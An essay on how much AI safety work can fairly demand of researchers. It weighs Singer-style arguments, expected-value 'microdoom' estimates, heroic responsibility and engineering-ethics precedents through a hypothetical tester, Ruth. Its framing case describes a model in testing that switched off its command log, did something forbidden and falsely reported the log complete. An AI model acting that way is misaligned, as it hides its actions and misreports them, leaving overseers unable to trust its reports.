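# How demanding AI safety work can reasonably be on individual researchers and engineers

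## What does AI safety work ask of people, and what would make a demand unreasonable?

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering that aims to find and reduce dangers from artificial intelligence, such as models that could help someone build a weapon or that act against their operators' instructions. Much of it happens at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest happens at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Here, "safety staff" means the people who do this work, wherever they work, and "capabilities staff" means people whose job is to make AI systems more powerful, whatever they think about the risks.

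How much anyone can fairly require of AI safety researchers and engineers depends partly on what a person must give up for the good of others, which moral philosophers have argued about for decades. Most of their examples involve a stranger who is drowning or starving. A job differs from those cases because it comes with an employer who sets the deadlines, a contract, a salary, and usually many colleagues who could have done the same work.

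### An invented case

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, tests models for dangerous behaviour at a frontier AI company. On a Saturday morning, she reads the results of an overnight test of a model that the company plans to release on Monday. In 11 of 200 runs, the model switched off the log that records its commands, did something the test forbade, and then reported that the log was complete. The result may be real, or a bug in the test's simulated computer may have switched off the log. To find out, she has to rerun the test and read the transcripts by hand, which will take until Sunday night.

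She loses the weekend first. The company releases a model every month or two, and something like this turns up before most releases, so over a year she may lose many weekends, along with sleep and some of her health. If the result holds up and she recommends a delay, she will be holding back a launch that several hundred colleagues have worked towards, and some of them will resent it. If her manager overrules her and she takes the matter further, she may lose her job, along with about $3 million in shares that would have become hers over the next two years. A confidentiality agreement may then keep her from telling anyone why she left.

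The invented details have real counterparts. Some outside testers now get days rather than weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Ruth's position also has a close precedent in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One man, called Dave in the paper, had started his company's AI ethics work and then left it. He had realised that he would be the one to see and report any problem that surfaced close to a launch, with "really no protections in place". He added that people in that position were often too junior to decide whether a launch should go ahead.

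Ali and colleagues call this pattern the individualisation of risk, in which an organisation leaves safety or ethics to particular employees, who then risk their careers and health by pursuing it. We cannot tell from their interviews how common the pattern is. The interviews were done before the frontier companies reached their present form, and many people declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements.

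### The costs, and who bears them

Ruth's losses are of several kinds. Lost time means hours worked beyond an ordinary week. Health losses include lost sleep, exhaustion, and physical or mental illness. Financial losses include forgone pay and unvested shares, which an employee forfeits by leaving too early. Career losses include missed promotions, poor references and fewer opportunities elsewhere. Relationships suffer at work when a tester holds up other people's projects, and outside it when partners, children and friends get only the time that work leaves over. Legal exposure is the risk of a lawsuit or prosecution, for instance over a breach of confidentiality. Moral distress is the strain of taking part in something one believes to be wrong, or of being unable to stop it, and unlike tiredness it does not go away with a few days' rest.

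Silence is hard to classify in this scheme. Someone who stays silent to avoid a lawsuit keeps her money and her job but still loses something. Some philosophers count limits on a person's freedom as costs, along with pains and lost pleasures, and by that broader definition Ruth's silence is a cost.

Safety staff at frontier companies can face all of these burdens. Doing their job well often means giving reasons to delay what everyone around them is trying to finish, so the work itself can damage their careers and standing. Some also worry about speaking openly. When OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in autumn 2026, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. They said they were dismissed for being outspoken or working with outside researchers, and warned of a chilling effect on those who remained, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment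 to safety* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind have asked to be freed from their non-disclosure agreements so that they can discuss AI risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought these pressures fell more heavily on co-workers from marginalised backgrounds, partly because those co-workers felt more obliged to speak up.

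The most obvious demands on capabilities staff are on their time and health. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026) summarises BBC interviews in which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks. One former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours in most weeks. The accounts come from a handful of mostly unnamed people, and neither company answered the BBC, so the figures are better evidence of conditions in the worst weeks than in a typical one.

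Staff outside safety teams also experience moral distress. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays a report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies doubt their unreleased models are safe to deploy, and that some fear executives will put profit first. Anthropic replied that it may slow or hold back releases even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI that its new safety requirements could slow releases. A capabilities engineer with such doubts is in one respect worse off than Ruth, because raising them isn't part of the engineer's job.

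People at nonprofits that test models have no shares in the companies they test, but they depend on those companies for access to unreleased models, which the companies provide voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". A company could respond to a blunt report by ending the whole organisation's access, and the report's author would know that while writing. If Ruth had worked for such a group, she might not have managed the rerun, because outside testers often share a single connection to the model and soon use up its quota.

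Government institutes outside the companies face the same release dates. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* summarises a Financial Times report that several staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models, had gone on sick leave with stress. The report linked low morale to tight testing schedules and worry about what the models could do.

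Short-term fellows, who join a research programme for a few months on a stipend, have the least security. Some have left a degree course or a steady job and moved to a new city. If they fall out with a supervisor over a safety question, they risk losing the reference they need for their next job. Those who work every weekend may be doing so to earn a job that does not yet exist.

### Three questions about one demand

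Suppose Ruth's manager tells her on Saturday that this may be the most important thing anyone at the company does all year, so she must stay until she has finished. The manager has drawn an instruction to an employee from a claim about what matters morally. Judging that instruction means separating three questions: what morality requires of Ruth, what her employer may ask of her given its power to pay, promote and dismiss her, and what she may choose to give if nobody has a right to insist on it.

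The answers are probably the same for this one weekend, because the sacrifice is modest, the possible harm is serious, she is the only person who has seen the result, and a well-paid tester can expect an occasional emergency. She would very likely stay without being told to.

Over a year of such weekends, there may be a good moral case for her staying on each Saturday, considered alone. But the company chose the release dates, and it could move them or hire a second tester. That makes it much harder to defend asking her to sacrifice her health to make up the shortfall, even if she would do good each time. She might still decide to do it, perhaps for a limited period, and that need not be a mistake.

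Now suppose the result holds up and the manager tells her to leave it out of the safety report. The employer has no right to ask this, and morality plausibly requires her to refuse. No employer would ask her to resign in protest and forfeit $3 million, and morality may not require it either, though many people would admire her for it.

There are limits to what a researcher may choose to do for her work. She may give up her own sleep, but it is less clear that she may decide that her six-year-old will do without her for a year, or that she may keep reading transcripts when she is too tired to notice what is in them.

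People easily slide from the question of how morally important the work is to the question of what managers may ask, and this has some consequences. A former employee of the UK institute, quoted by Kommersant from the Financial Times, said that the conviction of working on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management. One reading of that remark is that a belief about the work's moral importance has turned into a belief about what managers may ask, without anyone arguing for the step.

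### Four terms

Demandingness is how much a moral theory, a role or an employer requires a person to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* adds that only losses to the person under the duty count. If Ruth goes home and the model later injures someone, that injury is a reason for her to have stayed, but it does not make her permission to go home "demanding" on the victim. A duty can also be demanding when it requires no action. For example, Ruth has a duty not to sign a false safety report, and she could lose her job for refusing.

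An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern discussion to J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", which discusses acts such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others. A smaller example would be a colleague from another team who gives up her Sunday, unprompted, to read half of Ruth's transcripts. If she had stayed home, things would have gone a little worse, but she would have done nothing wrong.

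A role obligation is a duty that a person has because of a job or profession and that other people lack. Simmons (2012), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, discusses a stricter definition by the philosopher Michael Hardimon, in which the role's function determines what the duty is and the role itself makes it morally binding. Simmons disputes Hardimon's account of what makes the duty binding. This matters to Ruth because, if a role is binding by itself, her job title already settles part of what she owes. Otherwise, her duty needs another basis, such as her promise to do the job or the harm she is in a position to prevent.

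A fair share is what one person would have to contribute if everyone with the same duty did their part. The idea comes mainly from Liam Murphy, who argued that a person's duty to do good should not grow because other people neglect theirs.

### Tests of a reasonable demand

Arguments about whether a demand is reasonable tend to depend on how heavy the burden is, how much good meeting the demand is likely to do, how much control the person has over the outcome, whether they consented, what they get in return, and whether others do their part.

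As a sacrifice grows, the benefit needed to justify demanding it may grow faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral demands illustrates this with made-up numbers. Perhaps a person may refuse to suffer a headache only when the benefit to others is less than five times as great as her loss, but may refuse to lose her legs even when the benefit is nearly twenty or thirty times as great. Small sacrifices also add up, so asking someone to work forty weekends may be unreasonable even if asking for one is not.

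How much good Ruth's weekend of work is likely to do depends on facts she does not have on Saturday morning. If the model really hid what it had done, and the company would delay the release if it knew, her work could prevent a serious harm. If the release will go ahead whatever she finds, her work will do much less good.

Control concerns Ruth's authority. She can write a recommendation, but someone else decides, which was also Dave's complaint. It is an open question whether a lack of authority reduces what she owes or only what others can blame her for.

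Ruth consented only if she knew roughly what she was agreeing to and had a real chance to say no. TechSpot reports that some workers at Meta told the BBC the company had "drafted" them onto AI teams, and that a former employee said anyone who refused had to quit. Ruth, by contrast, applied for her job. But she applied to test models, which doesn't settle whether she agreed to work every weekend before every release.

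The financial rewards can be very large. Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares when the company went public in November 2026, an average of roughly $44 million each, as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Early hires hold far more than recent ones, and staff could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

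Such wealth can compensate for hard work, but it can also make leaving more expensive. Paper gains on Anthropic stock options totaled $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Option holders did not yet have the right to take the remaining $46 billion or so. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, said that very few people leave Anthropic and that staff understand what they could give up by going, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. His explanation is an outsider's inference, and people may also stay because they like the work or believe in it. A company could also compensate Ruth by giving her a week off after each release, a second tester, or the authority to postpone a launch.

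Other people's conduct matters too. Ruth may be at her desk on Saturday because nobody else could do the work, or because two fellow testers went home on Friday, the engineer who built the faulty log is not answering messages, and the executive who set the date never asked whether anyone could finish the tests in time.

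## Do extreme stakes justify extreme sacrifice?

Ruth's manager told her that her weekend's work might be the most important thing anyone at the company did all year. If that is true, and if AI could end human life, it is hard to see what in her private life could outweigh that work. This reasoning is older than AI safety and comes from Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality."

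### Singer's principle

In late 1971, nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medicine. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to help them. He assumed that suffering and death from these shortages are bad, and added the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, an adult who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death.

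The principle makes no allowance for distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as the neighbour's child. It makes no allowance for numbers either. Singer considered someone who reasons that £5 from every comparable person would be enough, and that he therefore owes only £5. The conclusion would follow if the others were paying, Singer replied, but they are not, and a larger gift will prevent more suffering. (Liam Murphy's fair-share limit denies exactly this.)

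Followed fully, Singer's principle requires people to give at least until giving more would begin to cause serious suffering to themselves and their dependants, and perhaps until it would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. Singer accepted that people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering. He acknowledged that people who wear themselves out become less effective, but treated this as a practical detail of following the principle.

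He also offered a weaker version, on which we must prevent something *very* bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought his argument needed only this version, which is probably true for someone choosing between famine relief and a new coat. But Ruth's health and a year of her child's life are both morally significant, so the weaker version doesn't require her to give up either. An argument for extreme sacrifice needs the stronger version, on which a person must give up even something very valuable if the harm she can prevent is bad enough.

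### Eight expected lives

Applied to AI safety, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human extinction would be at least as bad as the deaths of the eight billion people now alive.
2. If a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, she ought to do it.
3. Lowering the chance of a disaster counts as preventing a matching fraction of it.
4. Extra safety work by one person lowers the chance of extinction slightly.
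5. That fraction of the disaster is far worse than anything the extra work would cost her.

So she ought to do the extra work.

Only the second premise is Singer's principle. The third adds expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that Ruth's year of lost weekends lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight lives in expectation. Her weekends almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but there is a minute chance that they save everyone. Someone who accepts the third premise has to treat this as equal to pulling eight children out of a pond, and most of us would think badly of a person who let eight children drown to keep her weekends free.

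People in the field have worked out much larger figures. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post from 2023, measures careers in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom corresponds to saving 8,000 people now alive. The post's lowest estimate for one additional career is 10 microdooms averted, or 80,000 lives. Spread over forty years of 2,000 working hours each, that is one life an hour, so Ruth's sixteen-hour weekend would amount to sixteen lives saved. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post from April 2026, gives a low estimate of one life saved per year of work and a middle estimate of one every five minutes, at which rate an hour's lunch break would mean twelve fewer lives saved.

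If only living people count, there is still a limit to what these calculations can justify. If a year of weekend work by Ruth lowered the risk by one in a trillion, it would save 0.008 lives in expectation, the same as a 1-in-125 chance of saving one person. Many people would think she could keep her weekends instead.

Counting future generations removes the limit on the stakes, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. One commenter on the microdooms post used a figure from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, 10^36 people who could eventually live in the Milky Way, and calculated that each second of a typical safety researcher's work could be worth about 10^22 future lives. On the same figure, even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk would be worth 10^24 lives. The April 2026 post also has a high estimate, which assumes that everybody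 lives until the heat death of the universe and that the population grows by 2% a year until then. Its author gave the result as "broken calculator" and left it out.

With numbers like these, the fifth premise is true whatever Ruth stands to lose, because even her health, her marriage and her child's whole upbringing are too small to affect the result. A reader who finds this absurd can say that no true moral principle could require so much, or look for a mistake in how the argument applies to AI safety.

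### Is that too much to require?

Philosophers call the first response the demandingness objection. They usually direct it at consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. In *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015), Stephen White gives an example involving work. A woman dislikes her career and has saved enough to leave it and try to write novels. She would do more good by staying, giving away most of her salary, working longer hours and taking fewer holidays. It seems unreasonable to require this of her, and philosophers who raise the objection treat that reaction as evidence against any theory that does.

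Samuel Scheffler proposed fixing this by letting a person give her own interests extra weight, multiplying them by some number before she compares them with everyone else's. If the multiplier is *M*, her loss is *c* and the benefit to others is *b*, she has to help only when *b* is greater than *M* × *c*. Suppose Ruth's year of weekends is worth one fiftieth of a life and *M* is 1,000. Her weighted loss is then 20 lives, which is more than the benefit of eight lives, so she may keep her weekends.

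The permission works fairly well at that scale. But if 10^36 future people count, a one-in-a-billion reduction is worth 10^27 lives, and Ruth would need a multiplier above 10^28 to be allowed to keep her weekends. Nobody thinks a person may value herself that highly. So Scheffler's proposal would protect White's novelist but not a safety researcher who accepts the largest estimates of what is at stake.

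Shelly Kagan objected to the proposal for a different reason, which David Sobel describes in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. If the size of a loss gives someone permission to let harm happen, it should equally give her permission to do harm. Suppose Ruth could keep her $3 million in shares by leaving the bad result out of the safety report. With a large enough multiplier, her loss would outweigh the expected harm to the public, and she would be permitted to hide the result. Hardly anyone accepts that. A defender of the permission therefore needs a separate reason why people may not do harm, and the size of the loss then no longer explains which sacrifices morality can require. Kagan also pointed out that ordinary morality can already require large sacrifices. It forbids killing a rich uncle for the inheritance, however badly the heir needs the money. More generally, he held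 that an intuition without a good rationale cannot support a philosophical position.

A defender might answer that the trouble with consequentialism is how often it makes demands. Few people have a strong motive to kill an uncle, but there is always someone else to help. Garrett Cullity has stressed this difference between sacrifices a person makes once and sacrifices that recur. Each Saturday, Ruth weighs only one weekend against a possible disaster, and one weekend always looks small. If she may never count the weekends she has already given, she will never be permitted to stop.

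Sobel considers this version and thinks it also fails. If everyone fully complied with consequentialism, people's lives would on average go at least as well as under any rival theory, because consequentialism requires producing the most good. It demands a lot of people who are well placed to help and little of those who need help, so one can call it too demanding only by looking at the first group alone.

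In Sobel's main example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent though reduced life with one, while Sally will die without a transplant. Most people feel that requiring Joe to give up a kidney would be asking too much of him. But Sally could make the same complaint about a morality that lets Joe keep both kidneys, since it leaves her to die, which is a much greater loss than his. As philosophers use the word "demanding", only Joe's loss counts. Sobel argues that this usage already assumes that the costs a morality requires matter more than the costs it allows. Consequentialists deny this, so the demandingness objection assumes a point that its defenders need to prove. *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, in which Sobel maintains this view, adds that anyone who uses the objection has to explain which costs count as especially demanding, and why.

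Richard Chappell, in *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), calls the demandingness objection odd, because supposedly moderate views place far greater burdens on the worst-off than consequentialism places on the wealthy. Braddock, in *Defusing the demandingness objection* (2013), argues that our intuitions about demandingness are unreliable because of what causes them. Joe Carlsmith, in *Care and demandingness*, points out that nobody rejects a claim about facts or prudence for being demanding. If a doctor tells a patient that recovery will take a year of painful exercises, the pain is no evidence that the doctor is wrong.

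These criticisms seem largely right, but they establish less than they may appear to. Sobel concludes only that anyone who thinks Joe may keep his kidney needs another reason, and there are familiar candidates. Failing to save someone may be less bad than killing them, or Joe's ownership of his body may limit what others can claim from it. Ruth's evenings and health are arguably hers in a similar way. She may have given up some of that freedom by taking a job as a tester, and an engineer who helps build a dangerous model cannot so easily say that he is merely failing to rescue people. But neither qualification depends on how many people might live in the future.

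### Where the numbers are weak

The weaker premises in the case for extreme sacrifice in AI safety are the fourth and fifth, which are about what one person's work achieves.

The probabilities in these calculations are guesses. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a first-year university student choosing a career, concluded that a safety career was worth about $5 million a year in charitable donations. The student had found a forecasting tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while domain experts put it at 3%. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a median of 5%. The student used 0.75%, attributing it to a forecasting group named Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%, about 33 times as high. The student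 could not remember where 0.75% had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

That error made safety work look less valuable than it should have. But the other inputs are no more certain. The student assumed that each doubling of research effort lowers the risk by 5%, and wrote that nobody has measured this. The 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job was a "judgment call". In the April 2026 post, one author's middle estimate of the value of a year's work is about 25,000 times the low estimate.

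This uncertainty does not by itself refute the argument. If there is one chance in a thousand that Ruth's weekends lower the risk by one in a million, their expected effect is at least one in a billion, provided they are not also likely to do harm. So someone who believes in the stakes can say that not knowing the number is no excuse. A commenter on the microdooms post gave a partial answer, citing a 2011 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, on why people should not take such estimates literally. An enormous estimate based on very little evidence is more likely to reflect a mistake than an enormous opportunity. Health charities can compare their estimates with the number of children who survive, but nobody can observe how much a month of testing changed the chance of extinction.

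Safety work can also do harm. One commenter on the student's post thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Another thought that the hard part of any work on AI was making sure it did more good than harm. If Ruth is too tired to notice a problem in the transcripts and passes the model, the company will release it with more confidence than if nobody had tested it. If she keeps raising false alarms, her colleagues could ignore a real one.

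A third commenter quoted the default settings that the research group Rethink Priorities uses for a small AI safety project. Under these settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. As a rough estimate, suppose that any effect, good or bad, changes the risk by one in a billion. The expected gain is then 0.036 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 8, or a little over a tenth of a life, compared with eight lives in the simple calculation. Scheffler's multiplier would easily allow Ruth to go home when the expected gain is that small.

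If the sum includes 10^36 future people, the same discount still leaves more than 10^25 lives, so modesty about Ruth's effect makes no practical difference. The case for sacrifice then depends on whether her work is more likely to help than to harm. If the chance that its effect is good falls from 51% to 49%, an overwhelming reason to work every weekend becomes an equally overwhelming reason to stop. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI research that precisely. Someone who takes the astronomical numbers seriously therefore has good reason to spend time working out which projects help, and much less reason to put more hours into her current one.

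The calculations also wrongly treat every hour of work as equally valuable, dividing the value of a whole career evenly among its seconds to get a figure for lives saved per second. The commenter who produced the figure of 10^22 went on to doubt it. Most papers have little influence, some discoveries would soon have been made by someone else, and the effect of most research fades after publication. Dividing the whole field's achievements by the number of researchers similarly overstates what one more person adds. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) observed that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have.

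The same is true within one person's week. Ruth's rerun is worth little until she has read enough transcripts to tell a bug from a real failure, so the hours she spends finishing it on Sunday may be the most valuable she works all month. If she also works the next ten weekends, she will be doing less urgent reading with a worse memory and less patience. How much her output would fall is an empirical question. The calculation supports her staying this weekend much more strongly than it supports a rule that she should always stay, because the rule would include many hours in which she achieves little or makes mistakes.

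Even someone who accepts every premise has learned only what she herself ought to do. Singer considered the worry that people will ignore a moral code altogether if it asks too much of them. He thought where to draw the line for the best result was an empirical question, and he doubted that asking for more would do much damage. But he added that this worry bears only on what we should require of others. A manager who agrees with Singer would still need to show that requiring people to work every weekend makes the models safer. The requirement probably doesn't make them safer if it leads the best testers to leave.

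### Heroic responsibility

Many people in AI safety have met a version of unlimited duty that doesn't rely on arithmetic. It appears in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was one of the first writers to warn that AI might cause human extinction. In chapter 75, Harry and his friend Hermione discuss how to protect other girls at their school from bullies. Hermione thinks she has done her part once she tells a teacher. Harry replies that whatever happens is always your own fault, and that neither trying your best nor someone else being in charge is an excuse. "You can't think as if just following the rules means you've done your duty," he tells her. *Heroic responsibility*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that reproduces the passage, defines the idea as the responsibility to get a job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

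There is a gentler way to read Harry's talk of fault, though it sounds like a doctrine of guilt. According to HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, Yudkowsky endorsed the replies in an online discussion of the chapter, and the notes quote a reader who thinks it doesn't matter whose fault something is. On this reading, taking responsibility means deciding what you are willing to do about it. In the novel, this attitude can still harm the person who holds it. Hermione later dies, and in HPMOR's *Chapter 91* the teacher Severus Snape wonders whether his colleagues have sent him to Harry as a warning of where taking the blame for her death will lead.

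The idea is clearly useful in a large company. Ruth could send her result to the release team on Saturday afternoon, note that she had followed the procedure, and go home. The release team might assume that she would telephone if it was serious. Large organisations can fail when everyone follows the procedure but nobody checks that the problem has been dealt with. Someone with Harry's attitude would telephone the release team, more than once if necessary.

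Harry's standard becomes less attractive when a researcher has done her best and the company still decides to release the model. If trying her best is no excuse, she has failed, although the decision was never hers. If she has to do whatever it takes, she may also start to see the company's rules, and other people's right to decide, as obstacles. Yudkowsky has elsewhere defended moral rules that a person should keep however high the stakes, so his admirers can say that "whatever it takes" has limits. But Harry doesn't mention those limits in his speech, which is the part people remember.

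*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a short critique, points out that villains take heroic responsibility too. Osama bin Laden refused to leave the leadership of a global jihad to someone else, much as Martin Luther King refused to see himself as just one minister in one church. The critique advises checking the goal before admiring the determination. In AI, an executive who believes that only his own company can build the technology safely has the same kind of reason to work his staff to exhaustion and override anyone who objects.

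Other doubts concern human judgement. In the comments on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk about moral courage, one critic described people who persuade themselves that a plan is worth trying if it has even a 1% chance of working, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%. This 10,000-fold error is easy to make when using the expected-lives calculation, because with enough lives at stake any chance will seem sufficient. The critic conceded that someone with good enough judgement could take on heroic responsibility without such mistakes, but recommended staying closer to "the normal way to do things" because most people's judgement isn't that good.

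*Does Somebody Have To*, a Secular Solstice speech from the same community, keeps more of the ideal. The speaker says that sometimes somebody has to act and nobody else will, but that before taking responsibility for the world, you should ask how you know this is one of those times. On the first Saturday, Ruth can answer, because she is the only person who has seen the result. By the fortieth, the reason nobody else will do the work may be that the company has found she always does.

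### Guilt and the limits of giving

Yudkowsky himself has objected to the way people use Singer's pond. His *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child* (2021) is an excerpt from a work of fiction in which a teacher tells a class about an adult in very expensive new clothes who comes across a drowning child. *Both or Nothing*, a reply to the piece, quotes him as saying that the thought experiment works by getting you to "let your altruistic part hammer down the selfish part" until the selfish part can no longer speak in its own defence. He regards this as an attack on a person's integrity, whatever good it leads her to do. *Both or Nothing* agrees with much of this, but adds that people differ in how they want to settle conflicts between their own values, and that some may, on reflection, want the altruistic part to win.

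In the opening of his essay series *Replacing guilt*, Nate Soares calls guilt an "unhealthy and inefficient" motive. He describes people who feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse from exhaustion, and who wear themselves out to avoid the feeling. He finds this motive especially common among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. He wants his readers to feel that they are "still worthwhile human beings" if they stop before they collapse.

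Soares has not lowered his ambitions for the world, and he writes that what actually happens is what will count in the end. His claim about motives is that people can care enormously about an outcome without treating every hour of rest as an offence. This bears on Ruth's case because a tester who reads transcripts out of guilt will feel wrong about stopping whether or not the next fifty are worth reading, and so will find it hard to judge whether they are.

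But showing that guilt is inefficient does not refute Singer's principle. If Ruth would find more instances of dangerous behaviour after a good night's sleep, Singer would also tell her to sleep. Her only reason to rest would be that it helps her work, so if a drug let her go without sleep and stay just as accurate, she would have no reason to go to bed.

Julia Wise, who has written for years about how effective altruists can live with their commitments, observes in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019) that many young people in the movement believe cost-effectiveness should govern everything in life. She once believed this too, but now thinks cost-effectiveness is a tool for one goal among several. For example, giving to a friend's fundraiser is a way of supporting the friendship, and it doesn't have to compete with giving to the charity that saves the most lives. She advises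 readers to decide how much time and money to devote to improving the world, and then to use that amount as well as possible. She has since worried that the essay might push some people in the wrong direction, because plenty of people give very little to begin with.

Wise drew part of this outlook from the helping professions. In *Burnout and self-care*, Wise (2015) explains that training programmes for nurses, therapists and clergy often warn about burnout and teach people to keep boundaries, and that her own workplace asked every applicant how they looked after themselves. In these jobs, somebody always needs more help than one person can give, so managers have had to assume that staff will go home at the end of a shift with some of that need unmet. According to a summary of *Cheerfully* (Wise, 2013), her essay on giving, someone should stop making a particular sacrifice if it keeps making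 them bitter.

Sobel's Sally, who is dying, could still ask why Wise's readers may have other goals. Wise describes a way to live but doesn't prove that morality permits it. But her position gives Ruth a reason for taking time off that Singer's principle and Soares's case against guilt do not. Ruth can spend Sunday with her six-year-old because she is the child's mother, without having to believe that the rest will make her a better tester on Monday.

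## Do AI engineers and researchers owe more than other people?

As a mother, Ruth has a duty to her child that other people don't have. Her job as the company's tester may give her another duty that conflicts with it. A passer-by who heard that a model had switched off its log would not have to spend the weekend reading transcripts, but perhaps Ruth does. Engineers were arguing about how much a job can demand long before anyone tested AI models, and a dispute about a car bears most directly on her case.

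### The Pinto and the moral hero

In the 1970s Ford sold a small, cheap car, the Pinto. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and set the car on fire. After three teenage girls died in a Pinto in Indiana in 1978, the state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. Critics said a part costing about $11 would have made the tank safer. Some also asked why Ford's engineers had not spoken out.

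The philosopher Richard De George took up that question in 1981. He thought people had rightly attacked the myth that ethics has no place in engineering, but were replacing it with the myth of the engineer as moral hero. In his view, engineers in a large firm must do their work competently and tell their managers about dangers they find, but it is not usually their role to set policy or decide how much risk is acceptable. Almost any car could be safer if it cost more, and an engineer has no special authority over that trade-off. De George also held that no manufacturer should fall below the state of the art, and he set out strict conditions under which an engineer would have to go public. When those conditions aren't met, an engineer who gives up a career to warn people does something admirable that nobody can require.

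On this view, Ruth must rerun the test and report the results accurately, and someone else decides whether 11 failures in 200 are enough to delay the launch. This relieves Ruth of much responsibility, but it also suits a company that doesn't want her to raise the problem again.

Kenneth Alpern replied in "Moral Responsibility for Engineers" (1983) that engineers must be willing to give up more than most people. He started from everyone's duty to take due care not to contribute to serious harm, which means finding out what harm your actions may cause, taking precautions, and being ready to make sacrifices to reduce the danger. He argued that the more harm a person can contribute to, the more care she must take. Engineers can contribute to a great deal of harm, so someone who knowingly enters such work should expect to have to make greater sacrifices.

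Alpern also answered De George's point about authority, arguing that the power to make the final decision is only one kind of control. A dangerous product needs a design, and if the engineers who had good reason to think the product dangerous had refused to submit one, it could not have hurt anyone.

But Alpern's argument is about engineers as a group, and if only one refuses, another may do the same work. Although he took the stricter side in this dispute, Alpern also thought engineers needed a good deal of help to do what he required of them. He wanted effective regulation, legal remedies, and professional organisations that were prepared to censure employers, boycott them and strike.

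*Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a reassessment of the dispute, found a serious logical problem in De George's argument but defended its spirit. It held that engineers have no special duty to put public safety first and owe what any other employee in a relevantly similar position owes. Alpern could accept this, because his principle also applies to everyone. In practice, this view may extend the duty to more people. If a lawyer and a product manager at Ruth's company have both read her result, neither is excused from responsibility because they are not engineers.

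The electrical engineer Stephen Unger titled one of his essays "The Need for Heroes", but Lynch and Kline (2000), in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, point out that his book on the subject has several chapters on the help a dissenting engineer might get from unions, lawyers, regulators and engineering societies. Lynch and Kline think the debate offered a false choice between Alpern, who wanted engineers to be ready for heroic resistance, and the engineer Samuel Florman, who thought the public should rely on government regulation instead. Both pictured a single dramatic decision and paid too little attention to the months that lead up to one.

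Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The night before, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had advised against launching in the cold because the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund gave way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had accepted slightly more risk at a time over several years, and that each step looked reasonable in light of the one before. By the night before the launch, these precedents had left the engineers with a weak case for stopping it. Most other accounts treat the decision as a simple case of managers putting the schedule before safety.

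Suppose Ruth's company has already released three models whose logs had small gaps. On Sunday night someone will mention this, and she will have to explain why a fourth gap is different. It would have been much easier to object to the first one on an ordinary workday. Lynch and Kline are right that this kind of routine work can make heroism less necessary, but their advice is less useful to someone who joined the company last month, after the precedents were set.

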